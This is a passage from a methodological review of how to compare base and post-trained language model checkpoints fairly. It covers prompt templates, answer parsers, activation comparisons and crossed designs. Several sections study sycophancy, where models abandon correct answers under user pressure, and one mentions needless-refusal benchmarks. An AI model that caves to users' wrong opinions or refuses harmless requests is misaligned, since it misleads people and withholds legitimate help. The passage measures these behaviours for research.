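The placeholder text might bring out a real ability for reasons nobody understands, or it might just happen to suit these 500 problems. A researcher who tries enough prompts on the test questions will eventually find one that does well by luck, especially on a small benchmark. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one correct answer changes the score by 3.3 points, which is the difference between the 1.5B model's score with the Qwen template (20.0%) and its score with no template (16.7%).

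Researchers may also search for prompts more thoroughly for one checkpoint than for the other. If they try fifty prompts on the base model and one on the RL model, they will underestimate what RL added. Tuning only the RL model's prompt has the opposite effect. Both checkpoints should get the same number of candidate prompts and the same selection rule, applied to questions outside the test set.

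Wang, Dravid and colleagues used a good method for selecting an opening for the base model. They took 20 openings that the model was already likely to write and had it answer 30 training problems 16 times with each. They then kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often. This required no answer key or test questions, yet for Olmo 3 7B the chosen opening came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings on MATH-500.

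All of this is hard to apply to dispositions, because it isn't clear what the best prompt would be. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that a base model's opening words also changed how often it refused harmful and harmless requests. Choosing each checkpoint's prompt by its refusal rate would therefore let the researcher pick the result.

### When the scoring program creates the gain

A program that scores answers can treat two checkpoints unequally even when both receive the same prompt. Zongye Lyu (2026) studied this for RL on maths problems in *Same Answer, New Box*. (This is not the Lyu who led the work on Llama 2-Chat.) Many evaluations use an answer reader, a program that extracts the final answer from a model's response and compares it with the correct one. If RL teaches the model to put its answer in the place the program reads, the score can rise even though the answers stay the same.

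In one example, the base model Qwen2.5-7B and its RL-trained version both chose option B for a question about average speed. The base model wrote that the correct answer was B, while the RL model put B in a box. A parser that extracted only boxed answers marked the base model wrong and the RL model right.

To measure the effect, Lyu scored the same outputs again with a fixed answer reader. This program applies one set of rules to both models and accepts an answer either in a box or clearly stated in the text. With h for the original answer reader and f for the fixed one:

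reported gain = accuracy(RL, h) − accuracy(base, h)

gain in answers = accuracy(RL, f) − accuracy(base, f)

format gain = reported gain − gain in answers

On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the reader that only accepts boxes gave a gain of 30.6 points. The fixed reader gave 9.8 points, so the format gain was 20.8 points, about 68% of the total:

30.6 = 9.8 + 20.8

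When the fixed reader finds no answer in a response, it marks the response wrong instead of dropping the question, because skipping difficult responses could inflate a model's accuracy.

Across four pairs of 7B base and RL-trained models, the average reported gain on three multiple-choice benchmarks was 22.5 points. Only 4.0 points remained with the fixed reader, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. The RL training was in maths, and these benchmarks covered other subjects. Among the multiple-choice responses in which the fixed reader found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' responses contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the RL models'. On two maths benchmarks, both kinds of model put nearly all their answers in boxes, and readers that look only in boxes showed almost no format gain.

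Explicitly asking for a boxed answer in the prompt only reduced the format share from 86% to 79%. So two checkpoints may format their answers differently even when they get the same prompt with clear instructions.

The 82% depends on Lyu's fixed reader, which also misses some answers. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, without being told which model wrote each one, the share was 77%. In about a tenth of the sample, they found an answer where the fixed reader had found none, and these answers were correct more often for the RL models. The choice of reader affects single comparisons even more. The table shows the gain on the 500 ARC-Challenge questions when different readers are applied to the same outputs.

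| Where the answer reader looks | Gain from RL |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | +30.6 points |
| In a box or a clear statement in the text (Lyu's fixed reader) | +9.8 points |
| In a box first, then for a letter in the text | +1.0 point |
| On a line that begins with "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The third reader recognised some base-model answers that the fixed reader missed, such as an option written out on its own line. Lyu therefore acknowledges that 9.8 points is still too high for this comparison. A fair comparison needs the same rules for both models, and rules that cover the ways each model writes its answers.

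The result didn't hold for a larger pair. For Qwen2.5-32B and its version trained with an RL method called DAPO, format gain made up 2.1% of the reported gain, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The 32B base model already used boxes when the prompt asked for them, and the RL model rarely used them when the prompt didn't. Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% here would limit the main finding to models of 7B and below. The difference could come from the size, the training method or the base model, and one pair isn't enough to tell which. RL may also move answers away from where the fixed reader looks. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the score from the fixed reader fell by 19 points, but Lyu excluded the pair because the rate at which the reader found answers differed too much between the two models.

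These percentages describe outputs that Lyu generated, not the gains that the models' developers published. Lyu also surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 multiple-choice results outside the training domain. At least 13 of these were scored by programs that extract answers from generated text, so published comparisons could contain the same error, although its size there is unknown.

### Unreadable answers in tests of dispositions

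A study of dispositions also needs a program or a judge to sort responses into categories. If training makes more responses readable, more of them can land in any category. Suppose a researcher sends 100 borderline requests to a base model and to the same model after RL:

| Checkpoint (hypothetical) | Refused | Complied | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| After RL | 38 | 57 | 5 |

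After RL, refusals rose by 18 points and compliance rose by 27, but the refusal rate among readable responses stayed at 40%. Counting only refusals would suggest that RL made the model more cautious, while counting only compliance would suggest that it made the model more willing to help. Both increases came entirely from a fall in unreadable responses, which the researcher can see only by counting those responses separately.

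Many tests define one category as whatever is left over. A test of agreement might count every response that doesn't agree with the user as disagreement. A base model that rambles would look independent, and RL that taught it to answer clearly would seem to make it sycophantic. A test of honesty might check whether a model admits it doesn't know something and count every other response as a false claim. If RL made unfinished responses less common, the model could appear more honest even if it was no more willing to admit ignorance when it gave a proper answer.

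Format gain also has a direct equivalent in refusal measurements. The 2024 study of base-model refusals described earlier counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot". A base model might decline differently, for instance by explaining that the request is illegal. If training teaches it the standard phrases, the count goes up even though the model declines just as often. Rescoring the stored responses with a judge that recognises refusals in any wording would reveal this without running the models again.

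The sycophancy figures for Olmo 3 7B are less sensitive to changes in the number of readable answers, because Yang and colleagues calculated them as shares of scored answers. An increase in readable answers can't by itself explain the 11.7-point rise across the RL step. It could contribute if the answers that became readable only after RL came mostly from questions on which the model tends to agree with the user. Comparing only the questions that both checkpoints answered validly, as suggested earlier, would reduce this risk.

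## Comparing activations and token probabilities

A judge can recognise a refusal whether the prompt was plain text or used a chat template. Measurements inside a model are more sensitive to the template, because researchers usually compare them one token position at a time. A different template shifts the positions and changes the tokens that come before them.

### Why the positions have to match

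An activation is a list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer while predicting the next token. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Anything a template puts before a question can therefore change the activations of every token in the question.

In the plain-text version of "What is the capital of France?" shown earlier, the question mark is the ninth token. In the chat version it is roughly the 22nd, and the ninth token is part of the system message. Software can pair tokens by their text instead of their position. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to do this for models with different tokenizers. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the method compares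 the activations at "1989" and "9", where both models have processed the whole number. This would correctly pair the two question marks, but only the one in the chat version would follow a system message.

To test how much the template matters, Nakamura compared activations in the base and instruct versions of three models at the last token of 200 harmful requests, then counted the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the differences. For Llama 3.1 8B, the count was about 46 with native templates and 12 when both versions received the chat template. Using the chat template for both versions roughly halved the count for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A comparison with native templates would therefore have made the effect of post-training look two to four times as complex.

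The shared template still didn't isolate the change related to refusal. The main direction of change only weakly resembled the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the instruct model, with a similarity of 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. After Nakamura subtracted the average change on harmless requests, the similarity rose to between 0.50 and 0.86. Much of the difference between the checkpoints was a shift common to both kinds of request. The base model's reaction to unfamiliar markers could be part of that shift.

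Token probabilities depend on the earlier text in the same way. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

The prompt appears in every term, so the template can affect all of them. The answer also has to be the same for both checkpoints, because if each generates its own, the texts soon diverge and their positions no longer correspond.

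In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a base model the answers that its RL-trained version had written, so that both models processed the same text. They then compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every position. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL, a more conservative method. To follow the changes during another training run, they scored the final checkpoint's answers with the intermediate checkpoints.

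On average, the differences were largest near the start of the answer. Meng and colleagues link this to early decisions about how to approach a problem. An unfamiliar prompt could also contribute, since the prompt is nearly all of the model's context at the start and its share shrinks as the answer grows.

### Refusal signals in six pairs of models

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, show how a matched input can support one finding and weaken another. Each layer of the models they studied has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Weng and colleagues converted this total into next-token scores and compared words typical of refusing with words typical of complying:

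refusal evidence = log Σ exp(refusal-word scores) − log Σ exp(compliance-word scores)

An MLP has "written" refusal if the evidence for refusal rises when the MLP adds its output. Its score is the average rise on harmful requests minus the average rise on harmless ones, so an MLP that raised the evidence equally for every request would score zero.

The paper's main comparison covered 18 pairs of base and instruct models. It used the instruct models' chat templates and measured those models just before the answer, but measured the base models at the last token of the input. Total MLP writing was higher after post-training in all 18 pairs. It also seemed to move towards the end of the network, as the median share of positive writing in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

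For six pairs, Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison with identical plain text. Each prompt consisted of the label "User request:", the request, and the cue "Assistant response:", and they measured both models at the final colon. They checked that the token sequences were identical. The two Gemma 4 checkpoints had different default settings for the special token that begins a sequence, so the same text could have produced different inputs. Weng and colleagues turned off the defaults and added the same token to both inputs.

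| Pair | Total MLP writing, base → instruct | Share in last quarter, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

Total writing rose in every pair, although only slightly in Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 2 9B. This supports the claim that post-training changed the weights in a way that strengthens refusal signals, and that the change is visible without a chat template. We can't infer from this how often the models would refuse in plain text, because the score measures an internal signal rather than finished answers.

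The choice of words is another limitation. The increase remained when Weng and colleagues tried three other word lists on three pairs of models, but two of those lists came from the instruct models' answers. Like the phrase counts discussed earlier, the score could still miss other ways a base model declines.

The share in the last quarter rose in only two of the six pairs, so the finding that post-training shifts refusal writing towards late layers is limited to instruct models answering in their chat format. Post-training may have tied late writing to the chat template, or the instruct models may have worked differently because plain text was unfamiliar. The control can't distinguish these explanations. Weng and colleagues similarly treat the increase in strength as the consistent effect of post-training and its location as sensitive to context.

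### The parts of a model that carry a user's opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for what causes them to give in to users. They used multiple-choice questions, mostly on science and medicine, that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

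They tested each attention head, one of the units in a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. While the model processed the prompt with the opinion, they replaced the head's output at the last token with its output from the prompt without the opinion. With D as the score of the correct answer minus the score of the user's answer:

effect of a head = (D after replacement − D with opinion) / (D without opinion − D with opinion)

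An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. A small group of heads in the first half of the network carried the user's opinion. Heads in the second half retrieved whichever answer the model was going to give. Chen and colleagues identified these late heads using prompts that contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two answer options.

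To find out whether post-training created this mechanism, they repeated the tests on the base model. It had no chat template, so they used plain text. They also replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because a base model may not have learned that "I" refers to the user. They then reran the instruct model with the new wording but kept its chat template.

| Comparison of base and instruct | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
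|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of instruct effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |

Both groups of heads already existed in the base model. A slope of 1 means effects were about the same size in both models, so answer retrieval hardly changed. The early heads had larger effects in the instruct model, and Chen and colleagues concluded that post-training had amplified them.

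The wording matched, but the turn markers and any default text in the template did not. In the chat prompt, the user states the opinion and the cue for the answer is in the assistant's turn. In plain text, "The answer is (B)" and the cue "The answer is (" can look like two sentences by the same writer. The base model might therefore repeat B because it fits the earlier text, while the instruct model might repeat it because it defers to the user.

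The design limits this problem because each head's effect comes from comparing two prompts with the same template and checkpoint. The researchers never subtract a base activation from an instruct activation, and any template effect that is equal for both prompts mostly cancels out. The template can still change how strongly a head responds to the opinion.

This mismatch weakens the evidence of a difference more than the evidence of a similarity. The late heads had nearly the same effects even though both the weights and the template had changed. The template could have hidden a large change in the weights only by cancelling it head by head, which seems unlikely. The larger effects of the early heads could come from the weights, the template, or both. The correlation of 0.96 is therefore good evidence that answer retrieval survived post-training, but the slope of 1.33 is weaker evidence that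 post-training made the weights more responsive to opinions.

Chen and colleagues also report that the instruct model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison probably overstates the change, because choosing the strongest heads in one model favours heads whose measured effects happened to be high there. The slope doesn't have this problem because it uses all the early heads.

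### Some measures are more sensitive than others

In the Qwen2.5 results in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, the template changed the size of an effect without changing its direction. The study used 5,120 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as preferred. Each model scored an answer by the average log-probability it assigned to the answer's tokens. The margin is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, and agreement is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The models only scored existing answers, so unreadable output wasn't an issue.

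| Model size and measure | Plain text, base → instruct | Chat template, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, agreement | 69.3% → 72.3% | 68.9% → 77.2% |
| 3B, average margin | 0.16 → 0.27 | 0.18 → 0.50 |
| 7B, agreement | 72.6% → 77.1% | 73.2% → 77.8% |
| 7B, average margin | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.22 → 0.69 |

For the 7B models, post-training raised agreement by about 4.5 points in both templates, but it raised the margin three times as much in the chat template as in plain text. Agreement depends only on which answer has the higher score, so it doesn't change when a model that already favours the right answer favours it more strongly. At 3B, the gain in agreement also differed between templates, at 3 points in plain text and 8 in the chat template. The direction of the change was the same in both templates, so it is much safer to report than the size.

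Comparing the meaning of whole answers seems less sensitive to templates. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 305 models the same 600 prompts and used a separate model to convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. They trained a classifier on these numbers to distinguish 83 pairs of related models from 83 random pairs.

Leaving out the instruct models' chat templates improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points with each of three conversion models. The largest increase was from 93.2% to 95.8%. But the results varied by about 5 points between runs, and each test set had only about 33 pairs, so a single pair changed accuracy by 3 points. The improvement was consistent but too small to be strong evidence that plain text is better for this task.

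Raw text helped far more in the *Stemma* test described earlier than in the study by Wu and colleagues. In the *Stemma* test, a method based on next-token predictions performed close to chance when formats were mixed, whereas Wu and colleagues' method already scored at least 0.979 on a similar scale with chat templates. The two studies used different models and tests, but the contrast makes sense because two answers can mean the same thing even if the models gave quite different probabilities to the first word.

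### Identical tokens in different situations

Even when two checkpoints receive the same tokens, their embeddings for those tokens may differ. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers gave the models' chat tokens random embeddings before pretraining and left them unchanged until a later phase called mid-training. The random embeddings made mid-training unstable for the larger model, M.1, so the developers replaced them with averages of the embeddings of ordinary word pieces. They then briefly trained only the embeddings and the output layer so that the new tokens could adapt to the rest of the model. A checkpoint from before this change and one from after it would therefore have different embeddings for the same chat token.

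Two checkpoints may process the same prompt format differently, even after screening has removed formats that either can't handle. A base model can treat "User:" and "Assistant:" as labels in a transcript and predict how the transcript continues, whereas post-training teaches the instruct model to reply as the assistant. If an activation linked to agreement is stronger in the instruct model, the difference may reflect a greater tendency to agree, or just a stronger representation of being in a conversation with a user.

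*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same web and chat text. It uses a crosscoder, which breaks down both models' activations into one shared set of concepts. Some concepts specific to the chat model concern refusals, false information and the role of the template's own tokens. The same template token can therefore have a role in the chat model that it doesn't have in the base model.

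Their study also shows that the analysis can create apparent differences between models even when the input is identical. The standard crosscoder's training penalty can push a concept's strength in the base model to zero even though the concept is present there. This made many shared concepts seem new in the chat model. A version without this penalty largely avoided the problem.

Testing what an activation does in each checkpoint gives better evidence than comparing its strength. Suppose researchers find a signal in two checkpoints that seems to represent the user's opinion. They could remove it from each and measure how much less often the model adopts that opinion. They should also repeat the test with the same sentence quoted in a document, with no user present. If removing the signal has a similar effect in both settings for the base model but a much larger effect in conversation for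 the instruct model, the checkpoints probably use the signal differently, even though they received the same tokens.

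## Running every checkpoint under every template

Several of the comparisons above are ambiguous because one condition was missing. Maczan, for example, never ran the base models in the chat template. A crossed design avoids such gaps by running every checkpoint in every template. Four checkpoints and two templates make eight combinations, called cells, and the researcher uses the same questions in each. They can then calculate the native contrast, both shared contrasts and the interaction from one set of results.

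With open weights, running every checkpoint under every template takes more computing time but no extra training. Huang and Cai needed about 390 hours on H100 processors to measure yielding at 741 checkpoints. They tested every checkpoint with role tags and some with chat templates as well.

### Choosing templates and screening cells

Two templates are a reasonable minimum: one that the earliest checkpoint can handle, such as role tags, and the released model's chat template. If the chat template inserts a default system message, running it both with and without that message helps show whether a template effect comes from the markers or the wording. Hou and Tang's rerun of two Olmo 3 checkpoints suggests that the wording alone can matter.

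Researchers should settle the exact layout of each template on questions outside the test. In *Stemma*, Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed set of multiple-choice templates on held-out questions, discarded those that made a model strongly favour one answer label, and kept the one that produced the most valid answers. This rule doesn't depend on the behaviour under study, so it gives researchers little room to steer the result. Zhang and colleagues chose a template for each model separately, but in a crossed design it would make more sense to judge each template by its worst result across the checkpoints, because one unusable combination of template and checkpoint spoils the comparison.

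Each pairing of checkpoint and template needs its own screening test, since a base model can pass with role tags and fail with the chat template. Huang and Cai screened with 102 short stories that had clear moral verdicts. A checkpoint passed if its AUC was at least 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen story about wrong behaviour gets a higher "wrong" score than a randomly chosen one about acceptable behaviour.

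Checkpoints that Huang and Cai added later also had to pass a negation check. When the user's opinion changed from "wrong" to "not wrong", the model's verdict had to move away from "wrong" in at least 80% of cases. A model that just repeats the last verdict word it read would fail this check, although it might look very sycophantic in the main test. When Huang and Cai had no chat-template version of the story check for a checkpoint, they relied on its role-tag result. This is a weakness because passing with role tags doesn't show that the checkpoint understood the chat version.

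Identical settings can also put some cells at a disadvantage. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B school maths problems with different limits on output length. It scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024. In a separate run with thinking turned on, it scored 8.4% with 256 tokens, because it used all of them for reasoning. A limit that suits direct answers can therefore make a template with a thinking block look harmful. The limit should be high enough that almost every response finishes in every cell.

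### Calculating the intervals

Using the same questions in all cells makes the statistics simpler and more precise. Let s(i,c,t) be the score of checkpoint c on question i in template t, such as the share of its sampled answers in which it gives in. For an earlier checkpoint A, a later checkpoint B and templates a and b, each question has its own interaction:

d(i) = [s(i,B,b) − s(i,A,b)] − [s(i,B,a) − s(i,A,a)]

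The average of d(i) is the overall interaction, and with n independent questions its standard error is:

SE = standard deviation of d(i) / √n

This extends the usual paired formula for two models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) relates that formula to methods for more than two models. Every checkpoint gives in on some questions, whatever the template. Subtracting within each question removes that shared variation, which would otherwise widen the interval.

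A bootstrap gives the same kind of interval without a formula. The researcher draws n questions at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Each time a question is drawn, the recalculation must include its scores from all the cells. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) used this method with 20,000 resamples to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Its test sets had only 150 to 198 questions, and most of the intervals for individual training runs included zero.

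Answers to the same question are usually similar, so the common mistake of treating 32 of them as independent observations makes the confidence interval too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, avoids this by resampling whole groups of related answers.

The library can also estimate how many questions a study needs. Under the standard approximation it uses, a study needs about 1,560 questions per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55%, if the scores are independent. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about twice as many, because the interaction combines four uncertain rates instead of two. Pairing reduces both numbers, but a study with just enough questions to detect a shared contrast will often miss an interaction of the same size.

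Large grids also produce chance findings. Four checkpoints form six pairs, so three templates give 18 comparisons under a shared template, and about one will probably look significant at the 5% level even if training changed nothing. *evalci* corrects for this across every comparison, including those the researcher might prefer not to report.

Some published template checks have no intervals. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* resampled its answer pairs for the plain-text results but not for the chat template, so we can't tell from its figures how precisely it measured the difference between the two. Resampling questions also doesn't measure variation between training runs, and a second RL run from the same checkpoint might change the disposition by a different amount.

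### Deciding in advance what disagreement means

A researcher who sees the results first can usually find a reason to prefer one template. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how much freedom such choices allow. They compared three instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks, using up to 48 combinations of prompt wording, sampling settings, worked examples and scoring method. They fixed the list of combinations before looking at the results. For each pair of models, they then counted how often each one was ahead:

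reversal share = min(wins for A, wins for B) / number of combinations

On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the share reached 47.9% for one pair, so the choice of settings practically determined which model scored as more truthful. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, every possible ranking of the three models appeared under at least one combination of settings.

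Unreadable answers don't explain the reversals. One wording, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, lowered the share of readable answers to 88% on one benchmark and 91% on XSTest. But when Li, Fan and Zhuang kept only the combinations in which every model gave at least 95% readable answers, all six rankings still appeared on XSTest. They compared models from different developers and changed the instructions, not the chat markers, so reversals could be more or less common between checkpoints of one lineage.

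With only two templates and no ties, the reversal share can only be 0 or 50%, so it is more useful to report the contrasts themselves and write down beforehand how to interpret them. Suppose both intervals exclude zero. If the shared contrasts have the same sign, the study can claim a direction that holds in both templates and report the two sizes. If the signs differ, the effect of the training stage depends on the format.

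A contrast is trickiest to interpret when it is significant in one template but not in the other, because this doesn't show that the stage worked only in the first. An effect of 6 points with an interval from 1 to 11 is quite compatible with an effect of 4 points with an interval from −1 to 9. Only an interval for the interaction can show whether the effects differ. If that interval includes both zero and differences large enough to matter, the study is inconclusive. Huang and Cai similarly treated an outcome as undetermined when its interval crossed a decision threshold.

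The scale also needs to be fixed beforehand. Huang and Cai checked whether a model yields on the same questions when the two answer options swap places, first using probabilities and later log-odds. The switch was sensible, because a model that already gives in almost every time has little room to do so more often, and probabilities make it look insensitive to pressure. But the switch changed whether a model passed the check in 7 of 36 readings.

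### A planted answer and a neutral turn

Each run of Huang and Cai's test of yielding begins with a short first-person story. In one story, the narrator has baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write the model's answer themselves, and they run every story once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable". This planted answer gives all the checkpoints the same position to defend, including base models that might not have produced a usable answer.

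The user then replies in one of several ways. They may state an opinion that names a verdict, such as being "fairly confident this was acceptable", or challenge the model without naming one, as in "Are you sure?". In a neutral reply, they only mention having looked at the question again that evening. The model then gives a second verdict, which Huang and Cai read from the probabilities of the two verdict words.

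The neutral turn is needed because models also drop planted verdicts when nobody objects. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the average probability of this was 0.46, close to a coin toss. The capitulation score therefore counts only the extra changes that pressure causes:

capitulation = ½ Σ [P(flip after an opposing opinion) − P(flip after the neutral turn)]

The sum runs over the two planted verdicts. A model that always outputs "acceptable" flips every planted "wrong" and no planted "acceptable" after both kinds of user turn, so its score is zero, as it should be. The Olmo 3 7B base model scored 0.54 on the moral stories in role tags, which means that an opposing opinion made a flip 54 percentage points more likely than the neutral turn did.

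The score is an imperfect measure of sycophancy. The model defends a planted answer, and a flip counts even if that answer was wrong. Reading the probabilities of two words also skips the reasoning that a Think model would normally write first. On factual claims in the chat template, the effects measured this way correlated at 0.92 with those in sampled replies for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, but at only 0.52 for the Think model. The Think model's sampled replies followed an empty thinking block, so they lacked that reasoning too.

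### Changes from base model to released model

Besides the stories, Huang and Cai used 240 factual claims, half of them true, which the model had to call true or false. For ten released models, they report capitulation scores for the base and released checkpoints, each with role tags and with a chat template. The Tülu, Meta and Hermes models all come from Llama 3.1 base models.

| Released model | Role tags, base → released | Chat template, base → released | Change in role tags | Change in chat template | Interaction |
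|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.49 | +0.11 | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.39 → 0.68 | 0.26 → 0.56 | +0.29 | +0.30 | +0.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.29 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.35 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.06 → 0.12 | 0.13 → 0.23 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Meta Instruct 8B | 0.06 → 0.22 | 0.13 → 0.37 | +0.16 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
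| Hermes 3 8B | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.31 | +0.19 | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.20 → 0.13 | 0.23 → 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Meta Instruct 70B | 0.20 → 0.09 | 0.23 → 0.11 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.23 → 0.26 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

Post-training moved seven of the ten models in the same direction in both formats. All five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave in more after post-training, while Tülu 3 70B and Meta Instruct 70B gave in less. For Olmo 3 32B Instruct and Hermes 3 70B, the direction depends on the format. Hermes 3 70B, for example, appears slightly firmer after post-training when tested only in role tags, but less firm when tested only in a chat template.

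Neither claim is certain, because the scores were published without confidence intervals. If the change varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a guess, 240 questions would give a 95% interval of about ±0.04. Both changes for Hermes 3 70B would then be compatible with zero. Rounding scores to two decimals can also shift an interaction by up to 0.02, so the interactions of 0.01 and 0.02 in the table are no evidence of a difference. The interaction of 0.12 for Olmo 3 7B Instruct is more likely to be real, but it needs an interval too.

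A native contrast for Olmo 3 7B Instruct would take the base model's score in role tags and the released model's score in the chat template:

0.49 − 0.39 = +0.10

This is close to the change in role tags and less than half the change in the chat template. The released model scores almost the same in both formats, so nearly all of the interaction comes from the base model, which gives in much less in the chat template. The base model may really be firmer there, or it may follow the user's objection less well in an unfamiliar format, in which case +0.23 overstates what post-training did.

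A native contrast can fall outside the range of the two shared ones. For Meta Instruct 8B it is 0.37 − 0.06 = +0.31, larger than the change with either role tags (+0.16) or the chat template (+0.24).

The chat comparisons also may not all have used the same template on both sides. Huang and Cai say that they applied each lineage's released template to its earlier checkpoints. Tülu, Meta and Hermes use different chat templates, so each Llama base model should have three chat scores, but the table lists only one (0.13 at 8B and 0.23 at 70B). Three templates could give the same score to two decimals, but it seems more likely that one base measurement was used for all three comparisons. If so, at least two of the three comparisons at each size change the template as well as the weights. The Olmo 3 Instruct and Think models also share one chat score for their base model. The saved inputs for the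 base models would show which templates were used.

The choice of questions can matter as much as the template. With role tags, the Instruct route lowered Olmo 3 7B's capitulation on the moral stories but raised it on the factual claims. Even if results match perfectly under two templates, they can't support a claim about capitulation in general when all the questions are of one kind.

### What held in both templates

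The average score leaves out which questions a model gives in on. Huang and Cai recorded the effect of pressure on every question and tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the pattern of the released model. They first predicted the pattern from how the earlier checkpoint answered without pressure, then added its own responses to pressure and measured how much the prediction improved on questions left out of the fitting:

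gain = 1 − error with pressure responses / error without them

A gain of 0 means the earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure did not improve the prediction, and a gain of 1 means the prediction was perfect. The table shows results for opposing opinions on the moral stories, with the role-tag figure first and the chat-template figure second. A sibling is a model trained from the same base by a different route.

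| Released model | Base model | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 / 0.01 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.11 / 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.21 / 0.45 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.19 / 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.44 / 0.43 |

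In both formats, the model's own DPO checkpoint is by far the best predictor, except for Olmo 3 32B Think, where the SFT checkpoint is nearly as good. The ranking also held for the Olmo 3 7B models when Huang and Cai rewrote the conversation as a narrated story, even though this changed both the average score and the pattern. This is the strongest kind of result a crossed design can give, because the conclusion holds across several quite different ways of presenting the same exchange.

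If the DPO checkpoint already predicts nearly all of the final pattern, the RL that follows can't have changed much about which questions a model yields on, though it could still have raised or lowered yielding on all of them together. Olmo 2 32B is an exception, since most of its final pattern appeared during RLVR.

When RL starts directly from the base model, the answer depends on the template. The next table shows how well the Olmo 3 7B base model predicts the patterns of five RL-Zero models, this time using all 13 of the user's pressure lines.

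| RL-Zero model, by training tasks | Gain in role tags | Gain in chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| General | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Mixed | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Instruction following | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The general RL-Zero model seems to have kept most of the base model's pattern in role tags but little of it in the chat template. RL may have changed the pattern mainly in the chat format, or the base model's responses there may be too erratic to predict anything. These figures can't show which explanation is right, so a claim that RL left the pattern intact should name the format.

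### What changed with the template

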